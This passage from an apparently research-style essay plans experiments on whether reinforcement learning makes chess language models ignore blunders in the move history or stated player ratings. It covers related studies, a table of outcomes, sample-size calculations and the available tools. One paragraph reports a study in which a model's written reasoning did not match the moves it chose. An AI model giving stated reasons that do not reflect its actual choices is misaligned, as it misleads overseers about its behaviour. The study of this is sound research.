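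Reinforcement learning might also just make the most probable moves even more probable, as lowering the temperature does. This can make an imitator stronger without giving it a new aim. Shen and colleagues checked whether a single temperature adjustment explained the change in their models. It fitted only moderately well, and the size of the adjustment varied a lot between positions. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it also lifted some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it reinforced some wrong moves too. Also testing the model from before reinforcement learning at a low temperature would show how much of any change comes from this sharpening.

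The experiment also needs a copy of the predictor trained by reinforcement learning with no reward for good play. *Mixture of Masters* did something similar with ten models derived from Chess-GPT, each fine-tuned on one grandmaster's games. The reward depended only on whether a move was correctly written and legal. The researchers didn't reward strength because doing so would have pushed all ten models towards the same best moves and erased the grandmasters' styles. Legal play improved in nine of the ten models, but all ten drew more often and eight won less often. If a model trained like this also became less sensitive to blunders in the history, the reward for winning couldn't be the whole explanation.

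Other recent studies also used reinforcement learning, mostly on general language models:

- *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) rewarded either the best move or the winning probability that another network assigned to the chosen move. According to *Mixture of Masters*, the input contained only the position, so this set-up can't test the effect of history.
- *ChessArena* tried a reward based on where the chosen move ranked among all legal moves.
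- *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that learned from puzzles and then from a reward for matching Stockfish's best move.
- *Mixture of Masters* also mentions a 2025 model for Chinese chess whose input includes both the position and the earlier moves. Its rewards covered the format of the answer and the quality of the move.

None of these studies appears to have measured how the quality of the history or the stated rating affects play before and after the further training. The closest result comes from retraining Maia-2's final layer with correct answers instead of rewards, which removed most of the rating's effect in the selected positions.

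A model's stated reasons may not match its choices, so asking for them would be easier than running an experiment but could mislead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports that a language model fine-tuned to predict the best move directly became a strong player after reinforcement learning, but its written reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose. Training on sequences of several moves instead gave similar strength and more faithful reasoning.

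### Which result supports which explanation

| Move quality | Probes and legal moves | Effect of a higher stated rating | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse after its own side's blunders | Board still accurate, skill estimate falls | Recovers part of the loss | Skill inference |
| Worse after its own side's blunders | Board less accurate, fewer legal moves | Little | The model loses track of the board |
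| Equally bad after the harmless detour | Board still accurate, skill estimate unchanged | Little | The history is unfamiliar |
| The same after every history | Board still accurate, skill estimate falls | None | Win-seeking |
| Worse after the opponent's blunders, but with better results | Board still accurate | None | Win-seeking with traps for a weak opponent |
| Worse after its own side's blunders, but better than strong players after a clean history | Board still accurate, skill estimate falls | Recovers much of the loss | Conditional win-seeking |

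In the fourth row, the skill estimate helps show whether the model has detected the blunders. If the estimate falls while the moves stay equally good, the model has detected signs that the players are weak but still doesn't play like them. If the estimate doesn't change either, the result is much weaker evidence of win-seeking. In both cases, the training data must include weak players.

Comparing the model before and after further training can provide more evidence. Suppose the original predictor plays worse after blunders, the version trained to win doesn't, and the skill probe works equally well on both. Then the further training probably changed how the network uses its estimate of the players' skill. But if the training also makes the board probe more accurate after strange move histories, part of the improvement may come from tracking the board better.

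Real results will probably have more than one cause. A model may infer that the players are weak and also track the board incorrectly in a few games. The experimenter could then compare move quality separately for positions where the board probe is completely right.

### How many games or moves?

Suppose a model wins 60% of its games after a clean history and 50% after a history with blunders, and ignore draws. The difference corresponds to about 70 Elo points. To detect it with 80% power, meaning in four out of five such experiments, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

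n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385 games

All 36 conditions together would take 13,860 games. Showing that a high stated rating reverses part of the drop takes more, because this compares two differences. Detecting a 10-point gap between them takes about 770 games per condition.

The documentation of *chessLLM*, a hobby model, describes a test with too few games. The developer played 40 games against Stockfish for each of three rating labels and concluded that the label doesn't control strength. Two labels produced 5 wins, 3 draws and 32 losses each, and the highest produced 3 wins, 3 draws and 34 losses. A test this small could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 200 Elo points or more. The model's own rating was also only about 1131, while the lowest label stood for players rated at least 1500, so even a good imitator might have played as well as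 it could under every label.

Scoring single moves is more efficient because the model can face the same position under both histories, which removes differences in position difficulty and the opponent's later mistakes from the comparison. By the formula for winning chances, a difference of 10 percentage points over a 40-move game corresponds to 0.25 percentage points per move, if the opponent plays equally well in both conditions.

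To estimate the number of positions, suppose the history changes the model's move in 20% of them, and the two moves then typically differ by 15 points. The variance of the difference is about 0.2 × 15² = 45, and the experiment needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 45 / 0.25² ≈ 5,650 positions

The model makes two moves in each of the 5,650 positions, or 11,300 in total, whereas two sets of 385 games would require about 30,800 moves from the model and as many from its opponent. Picking positions where skill matters would require even fewer moves. If the whole effect occurs in the 22% of positions where Maia-2 switches to the best move as the rating rises, about 1,250 of those positions would be enough. Each position should come from a different game, because positions from the same game are too similar to count as independent evidence.

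### Are the tools available?

Most of the tools are public. Karvonen's model page, *chess llms*, offers the Chess-GPT weights and 31 snapshots from a training run, which could show when a model starts to depend on the history. One variant takes the game's result before the first move, so an experimenter could also prompt it to continue as the winner. All these models play worse if the game record doesn't start with a semicolon, and an experimenter could easily mistake this for an effect of the history.

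Jiao and colleagues have published their code for Maia-2, and Shen and colleagues have published their models and code. Carlini links to the source code of his chess bot in *chess llm*. The public repository from 2023 shows how to use proofgame, but that program isn't designed to produce a natural game in which only one side blunders, so an experimenter would have to generate many candidate histories and use Maia-2 to select suitable ones.

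It is also hard to find one model that suits the whole experiment. Chess-GPT and the models by Shen and colleagues receive the full history but no ratings. Maia-3 receives ratings but only a short history, and no version trained to win seems to exist. *UniMaia* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to predict moves from a text prompt followed by the game record, so its input can include both ratings and the full history. However, its predictions kept getting more confident after the training loss stopped improving, which could make its sampled moves less varied than human play.

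The cleanest solution is to add ratings to the game records and train a new predictor. Karvonen trained the larger Chess-GPT in 38 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Reinforcement learning takes more computation. For a model of about the same size, 2,000 steps took Shen and colleagues roughly 160 hours of computing time on Nvidia's H200, a much faster data-centre chip.
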